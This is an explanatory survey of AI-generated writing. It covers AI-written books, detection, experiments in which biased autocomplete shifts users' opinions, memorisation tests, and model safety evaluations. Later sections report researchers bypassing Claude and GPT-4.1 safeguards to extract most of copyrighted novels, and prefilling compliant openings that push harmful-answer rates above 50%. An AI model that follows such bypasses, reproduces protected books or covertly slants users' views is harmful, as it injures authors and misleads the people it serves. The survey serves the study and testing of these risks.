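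Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these books through Pangram's detector. It found almost no AI text in books released before 2023. The share of new books with detected AI text rose to 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. The growth in releases allows a rough check without a detector. If human-written releases had stayed at 120,000 a month and all other releases were AI-written, the AI share in late 2025 would have been 60%.

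The study counts a book as an AI book if the detector finds any AI text in its preview. Only about 5% of previews mixed human and AI text, so the detector classified most of the AI books' previews as entirely AI-generated. This suggests that AI wrote the passages instead of correcting a few sentences, although an author may have planned the book or rewritten parts of it. A preview also can't show who wrote the other chapters. If book authors use AI mostly to get started, as the newspaper study suggests opinion writers do, previews would overstate how much of each book is AI text.

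Readers use the AI books much less. Over six years, AI books get an estimated 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Their average star rating in the sample is also lower, at 4.22 against 4.46. Most of the gap in use arises because newcomers and authors whose earlier books sold less are more likely to use AI. Just over a third of the gap remains between the same author's books with and without AI.

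Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. About three times as many books came out in 2025 as in 2022. The gain came from moderately popular books, while the top 200 in each category and month were no more popular than before. A later version of the abstract, titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the increase only as modest.

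The paper finds no sign that authors who were already active published less. Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that a different study of more than 14,400 self-published genre novels on Amazon found that AI-assisted books are flooding the market and diluting sales. Both results could be true, because established authors can publish more books while selling fewer copies of each.

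Amazon's figures don't represent publishing as a whole. New ISBNs, the identifiers that traditional publishers give their books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, though self-published authors often don't use them.

### Individual books and disputed authorship

Coral Hart, a South African romance author, has published about 370 novels in 20 months, or more than one every two days. She told the news agency AFP that she drafted them with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (Wilkins, 2026, *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*). "I can now draft the whole book in one sequence", Hart said. She sells the books under more than ten pen names.

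Hart's case shows that someone can make whole novels with AI and sell them, but the details, including the claims about quality, come from Hart. One author with 370 titles has a large effect on a count of books. If many authors worked this way, the share of new books made with AI could be far higher than the share of authors who use it.

Other authors face accusations that are hard to settle. Futurism, which published Wilkins's article, has also reported that a novel was withdrawn from sale and that a major publisher cancelled a $2.4 million book deal, both after accusations that the author had used AI. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning short story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report no conclusive finding in their account of the case.

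The correction formula can't help in such a dispute, because it estimates how many texts in a collection involve AI, not which ones. As with automated fact-checking, many flags are false alarms when the thing being detected is rare. If 20 of 1,000 stories submitted for a prize were by AI, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would raise 18 correct flags and about 20 false ones. If half the stories were by AI, about 98% of the flags would be correct. The strength of a flag as evidence therefore depends on how common AI use is among the writers in question, and nobody knows that for a literary prize.

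## Experiments on the people who write with AI text and read it

AI suggestions change what people write, even when each suggestion is a single word. Suggestions that argue for one side of a debate also shift the writer's own opinion, at least for the few minutes that most studies cover. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to write with or without AI. If the experiment is large enough, the groups are otherwise similar on average, so the AI very likely caused any clear difference in their texts or opinions. Counts of published text can't establish that AI caused a difference, because people who choose to use AI may have written differently anyway.

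### Single words

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs each on their own phones or tablets. Each person used three keyboards: one that always showed three suggested words, one that never showed any, and one that showed them only when the model was confident, much as Smart Compose does. The researchers called a word predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions.

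Without suggestions, captions averaged 14.6 words, 6.7 of them unpredictable. With constant suggestions, they averaged 13.9 words, and the number of unpredictable words fell by about one, or 17%. Hiding the low-confidence suggestions didn't prevent this drop.

Skipped words may explain part of it. A writer about to type "green tennis court" may see "tennis" among the suggestions, tap it and leave out "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered at least one such shortcut. Writers may also have used a suggested word instead of a more exact one, such as "man" instead of "hitter". Arnold and colleagues thought of the skipping explanation after seeing the data, so it still needs to be tested separately.

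When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, detail and speed, participants chose the one that always showed suggestions 206 times and the one without suggestions 20 times. They also left fewer typing errors with suggestions. But they were writing one-sentence captions, with a model trained on captions. The program also urged 48 people who had ignored the suggestions in a practice round to try again. Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards have an effect of the same size.

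In related experiments that Arnold (2020) describes in a Harvard dissertation, phrase suggestions made writing more predictable than single-word suggestions did. Suggested phrases with a positive slant also led people to write more positively.

### Phrases and cultural style

Suggestions can also make different writers sound alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. They randomly assigned 65 participants to receive inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, while the other 53 wrote without them. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave.

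The model always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a festival. Indian participants usually kept typing until the suggestions fitted what they meant. Even so, suggested text made up 53% of their writing, compared with 42% for the Americans.

To compare the texts, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Studies of this kind often express such a difference as Cohen's d:

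d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The increase in similarity was just under a medium effect (Cohen's d = 0.44, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). Indians who used AI moved towards the style of Americans who didn't (d = 0.22) more than Americans who used AI moved towards the Indian style (d = 0.12).

AI suggestions made people's writing more alike even when the task called for no cultural references. Agarwal and colleagues trained a program to tell which country a writer came from, and its accuracy on the leave emails fell from 83% without AI to 60% with it. Better grammar didn't explain the convergence, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. In the essays about Diwali, one person writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while essays written with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts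 and family gatherings, which would suit almost any holiday.

The experiment was small, and its statistics make the result look more certain than it is. Texts from the 53 people who wrote alone formed 2,784 pairs of Indian and American texts, and the test treats each pair as a separate observation even though every text appears in many pairs. The evidence that suggestions changed people's preferences is weak, since three of the 36 Indians who wrote with AI wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 who wrote without it.

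*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger analysis covering more than 880,000 texts, also found that AI makes writing more uniform across writers. Rewriting by language models kept the main content but cut the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

### Sentences that take a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant that favors one opinion can pass it on to its users. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested about two sentences when they paused typing. For 508 of them, hidden instructions told the model to argue that social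 media is good for society, and for the other 491, to argue that it is bad.

Separate judges then labelled every sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. People with the favourable or critical assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for their assistant's view. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average by about 0.29. The standard deviation was 0.58, so the effect size d was 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5.

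The effect on opinions was less than half as large. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). The session took six minutes on average, so the survey measured opinions very soon after the writing.

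Haste adds to the effect but doesn't seem to explain all of it. Participants earned $1.50 for the session, so they may have accepted any suggestion to finish sooner. The effect on the writing was 0.38 among those who wrote their posts in less than 160 seconds, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. The comparison by writing time is imperfect, though, because slow writers may differ from fast ones in other ways.

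The strong bias is a more serious limitation. Of the full sentences the model suggested, 86% supported the assigned side. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to find out what such an assistant could do. An ordinary assistant without hidden instructions would probably have a weaker effect on most topics.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions matched their own views, and only 30% did when the suggestions opposed their views.

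### The follow-up experiments and their warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led two further experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Four of the five researchers behind the social media study worked on them, so they were not an independent replication, but their designs addressed several doubts about that study. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

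In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. Compared with writing alone, the suggestions moved opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The list moved them less, so new information can't account for the whole effect.

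Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Comparisons with a self-selected group like this are usually unreliable, but here the selection probably made the shift look smaller. People in the social media study accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, so those who accepted none would be expected to hold opinions further from the model's.

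The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4. The opinions of people who received suggestions moved towards the model's position, while the control group's didn't.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither group shifted less than people who received no warning. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

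Like the social media study, these experiments measured only short-term effects, and they can't identify what caused them. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the model's arguments may be the easiest to recall when the survey begins. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people using an opinionated inline assistant, describes a change in the writing process that could come before either. Writers evaluated and expanded on what the assistant presented instead of searching their memory for ideas. This would help explain why rejected suggestions can matter, since a writer has to consider a suggestion to reject it.

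### Sentences compared with paragraphs

Few experiments compare AI suggestions of different lengths. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei et al., 2024) did so with 131 people from an American university's health system. Each person wrote three argumentative texts of at least 250 words: one without AI, one where they could request sentences of up to 30 tokens, and one where they could request paragraphs of up to 150 tokens. GPT-3 supplied five options at a time.

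The researchers avoided the online platforms that supply most participants for such studies. They ran the sessions over video calls with cameras on and screens shared, so that nobody could secretly use ChatGPT, and they paid bonuses for good writing. These precautions reduce some of the usual doubts about paid volunteers, but the task was still artificial.

Dhillon and colleagues compared writing alone with writing with AI suggestions of a sentence or a paragraph. Two people rated the quality of each text from 1 to 7. Compared with writing alone, quality fell by 0.29 points with sentence suggestions and rose by 0.18 with paragraph suggestions. Productivity, measured in words per unit of time, also improved only with paragraph suggestions. The researchers suggest that a single sentence interrupts writers without giving them much to build on, whereas a paragraph gives them a structure they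 can adapt. People who didn't write regularly benefited most.

The AI help moderately reduced writers' sense of ownership of the text and their satisfaction with it. The researchers asked about both right after each task.

The gain from paragraph suggestions is small, and the order of the tasks may have contributed to it. Of the 131 participants, 78 received paragraph suggestions straight after writing with sentence suggestions, so they had just practised with the tool. Nobody received them straight after writing without AI. Both kinds of suggestion would probably be better now, because GPT-3 is far weaker than current models.

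### Whole paragraphs in the writer's name

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model writes the entire text. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and participants could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

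Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so saving effort can't explain the preference. In just over half of the cases when they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The comparison was between the AI version, with any edits, and the same writer's own paragraph. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI version made writers seem:

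- 23.4 points more informative
- 9.5 points clearer
- 7.8 points more confident
- 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions

Most writers said they would be happy for AI to make them seem clearer and more informative, but not more extreme. Yet in a second experiment with 669 new writers, a warning didn't make them edit more or choose the AI version less often.

Changing the model's output worked better than warning the user. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. The researchers then had the model produce several versions and used a program trained on readers' ratings to choose the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also made the paragraphs seem less clear and confident, and writers preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

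*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that extensive use of a language model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. This seems to be the opposite of what Röttger and colleagues found, but the instructions may explain the difference. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, while a model that receives only a question may well present both sides. If participants chose how much to use the model, undecided people may also have relied on it more. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that models changed the meaning of essays when asked only to correct the grammar.

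Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check a text more carefully when their job or reputation depends on it. Their participants had little to lose, so 23% may be a low estimate of how often people edit AI drafts at work.

### Whether readers can tell

People without special experience have struggled for years to recognise AI text. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it asked people to distinguish the model's news articles of about 200 words from human-written ones. They were right about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 86% of articles from a deliberately weak model.

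Newer tests include texts that a person wrote and a model then revised. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the small model Gemma 3 revise six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. The 214 participants, all regular LinkedIn users, each judged four posts, and 49% of their judgments were correct. When unsure, they assumed that a person had written the post, which lowered their accuracy because three of the four posts were AI-altered.

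Experience with language models can make people much better at recognising AI text. In 2025, Jenna Russell and colleagues tested whether people could tell which of 300 English non-fiction articles were AI-generated. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. The task was easier in some ways than spotting a revised LinkedIn post, because these readers had whole articles to examine and models had written the AI articles from scratch. The result still shows that AI text had recognisable patterns that most readers didn't know to look for.

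*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, an experiment in which some participants received feedback on their answers, found no consistent link between people's attitudes to AI and how well they recognised its writing.

### Which text readers prefer

Readers' preferences depend on how the model was trained and on who is reading. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models and writers with graduate training in creative writing imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. 159 expert and ordinary readers compared the passages without knowing which ones AI had written.

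When the models had only instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and anything lower means a preference for the human writer. Ordinary readers' preferences were mixed. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on each author's complete works reversed the experts' preference, and the odds ratio for quality rose to 1.87.

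A short passage can succeed on style alone, without a plot that holds together for 300 pages, so the result is weak evidence about whether readers would prefer a whole novel by the same model. The experiment also compared the model's passages with human imitations of the famous authors, not with the authors' own work.

### Trust and persuasion

Röttger and colleagues used a game with real money to measure trust. Each of 802 readers received 20 pence and decided how much to send to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive three times what the reader sent and could return some of it. Readers sent an average of 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI assistance than to those who had written alone.

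AI-assisted paragraphs were also slightly more persuasive. Among 7,996 readers who rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading, the AI versions moved opinions 1.41 points more than the human ones on a 100-point scale. The AI versions had no significant advantage when they left readers with much the same impression as the writer's own paragraph, but a 2.87-point advantage when the impressions differed greatly. AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so some of the 2.87-point advantage may come from comparing good AI text with poor human text.

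Light revision of competent text seems to have less effect. Joos and colleagues found that AI revision of LinkedIn posts did not, on average, change how much readers trusted them. One version of the instructions did raise trust. It asked the model to add a new idea, which the post's author had neither supplied nor checked.

Conversation gives a model more opportunities to persuade. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published three experiments, with nearly 77,000 participants, that tested how well 19 models could persuade people on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best. The researchers checked more than 460,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

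That study also followed some participants for longer than the writing experiments did, and more than a third of the original shift in opinion remained a month after their conversations. The shifts measured after co-writing could plausibly last too, but they may fade at a different rate because suggestions in a text box differ from a conversation in which a model openly argues.

### Influence and the size of the machine's share

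The clearest test of how the division of work matters is in the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, because they chose at random how much of the writer's own material the model received. They averaged the size of the change in readers' impressions over 20 qualities, each rated from 0 to 100:

| What the model received | Average change in impression (points) |
|---|---|
| A rating of agreement | 10.5 |
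| The writer's reasons as bullet points | 10.2 |
| The writer's paragraph, with a request to improve it | 6.0 |
| The writer's paragraph, with a request to rewrite it | 4.8 |

The change roughly halved when the writer supplied a full paragraph. It was almost the same whether the writer gave reasons or a single number, so the writer's own wording seems to matter more than a list of points. The experiment varied how much the writer contributed, but the texts were all about a paragraph long.

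*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* also suggests that a model influences writers more when it contributes more. In this 2026 experiment, 47 people wrote with and without AI, and their texts followed the model's more closely when it gave a complete answer than when it gave a partial suggestion. But the complete answers were for an analytical task and the partial suggestions for a creative one, so the type of task could explain the difference.

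Comparing separate studies can't settle the question, partly because the length of a suggestion doesn't reliably indicate how much of the text the AI wrote. Agarwal and colleagues limited suggestions to ten words, yet the suggestions made up about half of what people wrote. The assistant in the social media study offered whole sentences, but most of the finished sentences contained none of its words. In the standardised-testing experiment, opinions shifted even among people who rejected every suggestion, so that the model wrote none of their text.

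None of these co-writing experiments compares how short suggestions and complete drafts affect the writer's own opinion, and their tasks range from a caption to a text of about 250 words. The effect may not keep growing with length. People may change their minds because they infer their beliefs from what they have written. If so, someone who asks an AI for a 20-page report and skims it may be less affected than someone who writes five sentences with a biased assistant, although the report could still influence everyone who reads it closely.

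## Safety tests of the models: copied training text and harmful answers

Developers also test the models themselves, and longer output has changed what they test for. Smart Compose could cause harm by revealing details from one person's email to another, or by guessing someone's sex wrongly. A model that writes whole documents could also reproduce most of a copyrighted novel or write usable instructions for a serious crime.

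### What Google blocked in Smart Compose

In January 2018, a Google research scientist noticed that Smart Compose suggested a male pronoun for an investor. According to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, but none was free of bias, and Google then blocked gendered pronouns. Google told Mashable that the block was already in place when the feature launched that May.

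Google's ban on gendered pronouns in Smart Compose affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which the tool would have made a suggestion. Google also banned expletives, racial slurs, and mentions of business rivals and tragic events, and had staff outside the United States look for local problems. But a list of banned words blocks only the words someone thought to include. At the time, Google's and Apple's predictive keyboards still completed "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman".

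A list can't protect privacy, because almost any sequence of words or digits might be someone's secret. Even with names and phone numbers masked, the training data could still have contained an unusual phrase from a confidential business email. Chen and colleagues checked for such phrases with a test from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018).

### Planting a secret

The test measures whether a model has memorised a random string that researchers planted in its training data. The string's probability alone reveals little. A good model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a fairly high probability even if the rhyme is missing from its training text, and random digits a low one even if they are present. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the planted string with all the strings they could have planted instead:

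1. Choose a sentence with a gap for, say, a six-digit number, and fill the gap at random.
2. Insert the sentence into the training data, once or many times, and train the model as usual.
3. Have the model assign a probability to each of the million possible sentences, and sort them from most to least probable.
4. Find the planted sentence's rank and calculate its exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

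If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 20 bits, the maximum for six digits. Someone who could see the model's probabilities would get the number on the first guess, instead of needing about 500,000 guesses on average. At rank 1,000, the exposure is about 10 bits. A number the model had never seen would rank around 500,000, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit.

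In one experiment, a nine-digit number planted in the training data was the most probable of a billion candidates according to the model. The second most probable number differed by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. Greedy decoding still would not have produced the planted number, because it began with 2 and the most probable first digit was 0. Exposure, which is based on this ranking, can therefore detect a memorized secret that the model's ordinary output doesn't reveal.

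For Smart Compose, the researchers planted phrases of five or seven random words in the training data, between one and 10,000 times each, and trained the model on a billion sequences. They assumed an attacker would already know the first two and last two words. The rarest phrases had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, which puts a phrase in the top thousandth of possible phrases. With three unknown words and a vocabulary of 50,000, the maximum would be about 47.

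A small translation model did much worse than Smart Compose, completely memorising a planted sentence that was inserted four times among 100,000 sentence pairs. Smart Compose memorised less largely because its training data was so vast that each planted phrase appeared relatively rarely. Stopping training early did not solve the problem either, since exposure in another small model peaked at about the point where the model predicted new text best. Only differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single example and adds noise during training, eliminated memorisation, but it made the model somewhat less accurate.

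Researchers still use exposure to measure memorisation. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned models, where it can detect slight memorisation even when no response contains the planted code. Exposure depends on the number of possible strings, so values from different tests are comparable only if that number is the same.

### From passages to books

Later studies looked at what models reproduce, and the copied passages grew longer. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others examined 1,800 samples of text from GPT-2 and confirmed that 604 contained memorised passages, some with people's names and contact details. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to memorise more in languages with less training text than in similar languages with more.

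*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest passage copied in a 2023 study of ChatGPT was slightly over 4,000 characters, or about 700 words. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose weights anyone can download and measured how much of 200 books they had memorised. The amount varied widely by model and by book. In the most extreme cases, a model could generate nearly the whole book, as Llama 3.1 70B did with the first Harry Potter novel. An average over random training text would hide such cases, which matter because copyright protects particular works.

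Larger models generally memorise more. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the extraction rate for *The Great Gatsby* was 1.2% with the smallest Llama 2 model and 20.9% with the largest, which has ten times as many weights. Tests that look only for exact copies miss some memorisation. One passage had no chance of being reproduced word for word under the study's settings, but an 86% chance of being reproduced with at most five small edits.

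### What commercial models reproduced

Commercial models have safeguards against copying that downloadable ones often lack. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models on 13 books. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a direct request to continue a book. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get round the safeguards. They measured the result as

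near-verbatim recall = words in matching passages / words in the book

A passage counted as copied only if it contained at least 100 matching words with only small gaps between them, and the passages had to come in the same order as in the book. This rule misses some real copying but makes coincidental matches very unlikely. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Safeguards bypassed first? | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of main run |
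|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but even GPT-4.1's 4% came to about 3,200 words.

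These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and most results come from a single run. The researchers had also mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so the figures are weak evidence about a typical book. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening accurately.

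GPT-4.1 scored 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, but its text still used the novel's characters and elements of its plot. Copyright law can cover that kind of imitation too.

### The developers' response and the courts

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days before publication. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, though the paper doesn't link this to the findings. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

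The results seem to conflict with developers' earlier statements. In 2023, Google told the US Copyright Office that its model contained no copy of the training data, and OpenAI said that its models don't store copies of what they learn from, according to Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry*. OpenAI's lawyers have also argued, in a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, that normal people don't use its products to extract articles.

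In ordinary use, up to 15% of models' output matched existing text on the internet, according to a 2024 study by researchers at ETH Zurich, reported in heise online's *Autocomplete*. The study counted matches as short as 50 characters, about eight words, and many of those would be stock phrases.

More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse AI developers of infringing copyright. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented AI companies in such cases. If the prediction is right, extracting most of a novel for $2.44 with no safeguards to bypass would matter more than extracting nearly all of it for $120 after bypassing them. A German court took a stricter view, ruling that memorised text inside a model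 can itself be an infringing copy, and OpenAI appealed.

### How long a match has to be

Whether a model is judged to have memorised a book depends partly on the minimum length of matching text that counts. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The prompts were plot summaries of short excerpts. By the paper's main measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

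Cooper, who also worked on the two studies of books described above, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that this measure is invalid. It counts any run of five matching words from any of 100 attempts at each excerpt, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries also supply names, events and some of the book's own wording, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases without having memorised them. In 24 of the 243 results, coverage was between 20% and 51%, even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

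*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* has no test on books published after the models' training, which would show how often such matches arise by chance. In a different check, fine-tuning on synthetic text led to what the paper calls near-zero extraction. But Cooper points out that GPT-4o still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* in that check by the five-word measure. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which exceed 460 words, as genuine. They show that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised passages, but they don't support the claim that it makes the model reproduce most of a book.

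Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much short matches can overstate memorisation. They tested whether OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, could reproduce the next 10 tokens of Wikipedia passages exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages it had trained on and 1.84% of comparable passages it had not. About 24% (1.84 / 7.54) of the apparent memorisation was therefore text the model could predict without having trained on it.

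Cooper and colleagues use a remedy similar to the one in *The Secret Sharer*, counting a passage as memorised only if its probability is higher than comparable text outside the training data would explain. For Llama 3.1 70B, this threshold was as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage in some books, so a passage could count as memorised even if it was far too improbable for anyone to obtain by sampling. They therefore call a memorised passage extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

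### Testing for dangerous answers

Testers can check for copied training text by comparing a model's output with the original, but they judge a dangerous answer by how much it would help someone do harm. Developers publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model and its risks, and use them to help decide how to release the model.

Tests for the most serious risks, such as biological weapons, start with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, for what purpose, and what that person lacks. A novice might need a complete plan, while a trained scientist might need help with one difficult step. Multiple-choice questions can test a model's factual knowledge but not its ability to produce a coherent plan, so testers also set tasks that need a long, specific answer. They often use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals would hide what it can do.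 Experts then grade the answers against a rubric, a list of what a correct and complete answer must contain.

The grades need to be compared with what people can do without the model, because they may be able to find the same information by searching the web. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on such tasks, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. Those with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

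Later models helped more. In a trial for the May 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4's uplift, its group's score divided by the internet-only group's score, was about 2.5. This ratio depends heavily on the internet-only group's score. If that group had scored 35%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 1.8.

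Testers also have to separate a dangerous answer from one that merely complies. In 2024, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that earlier tests often counted vague or useless answers as successful attacks. Their StrongREJECT benchmark uses

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A compliant answer rated 0.2 for specificity and 0.4 for convincingness scores 0.3. Many supposed methods of bypassing a model's safeguards looked much less effective by this measure, partly because they made the model's answers worse.

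After estimating what someone could do if a model's safeguards failed, testers run a second round of tests with the safeguards on to measure how often they fail. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers (separate models that check requests and answers) against 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

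### Whether safety lasts through a long answer

A model usually refuses in its first sentence, and safety training may have little effect on the text after that. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions and found that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. When the researchers supplied the opening of a compliant answer, the rate of harmful answers from a small Llama 2 model rose from near zero to more than 50%. The rate stayed below 5% after extra training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. The weakness arises partly because a model predicts each token from the text so far, so a compliant opening makes further compliance likely.

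The book experiments are a rare test of safeguards over very long output, and the safeguards failed at different points. GPT-4.1 always refused eventually (in the Harry Potter run, at the end of the first chapter), but it sometimes granted the identical request later. Grok 3 reproduced text from *1984* until the 24th request to continue, then refused. Once Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past its initial refusal, it often continued for hundreds of requests. These patterns may not apply to requests for dangerous instructions, because developers may train models to treat those requests differently from copying.

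Other research on length has mostly tested long inputs. LongSafety, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,543 test cases with an average of about 5,400 words of context. Most of the 16 models tested gave safe responses less than 55% of the time, and doing well on short prompts didn't guarantee doing well on long ones. These results don't show whether a model's writing stays safe late in a long report of its own.

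Small risks add up over a long text, just as errors do. If each section independently had a 0.1% chance of containing something unsafe, a document of 100 sections would have a 9.5% chance, and a test of the opening section alone would miss most of that risk.

Anthropic's output classifier partly addresses this problem by checking the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop the text midway. But a filter that checks each call in a writing pipeline separately can't detect harm that appears only when the parts are combined.

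### Ability, grading and awareness of tests

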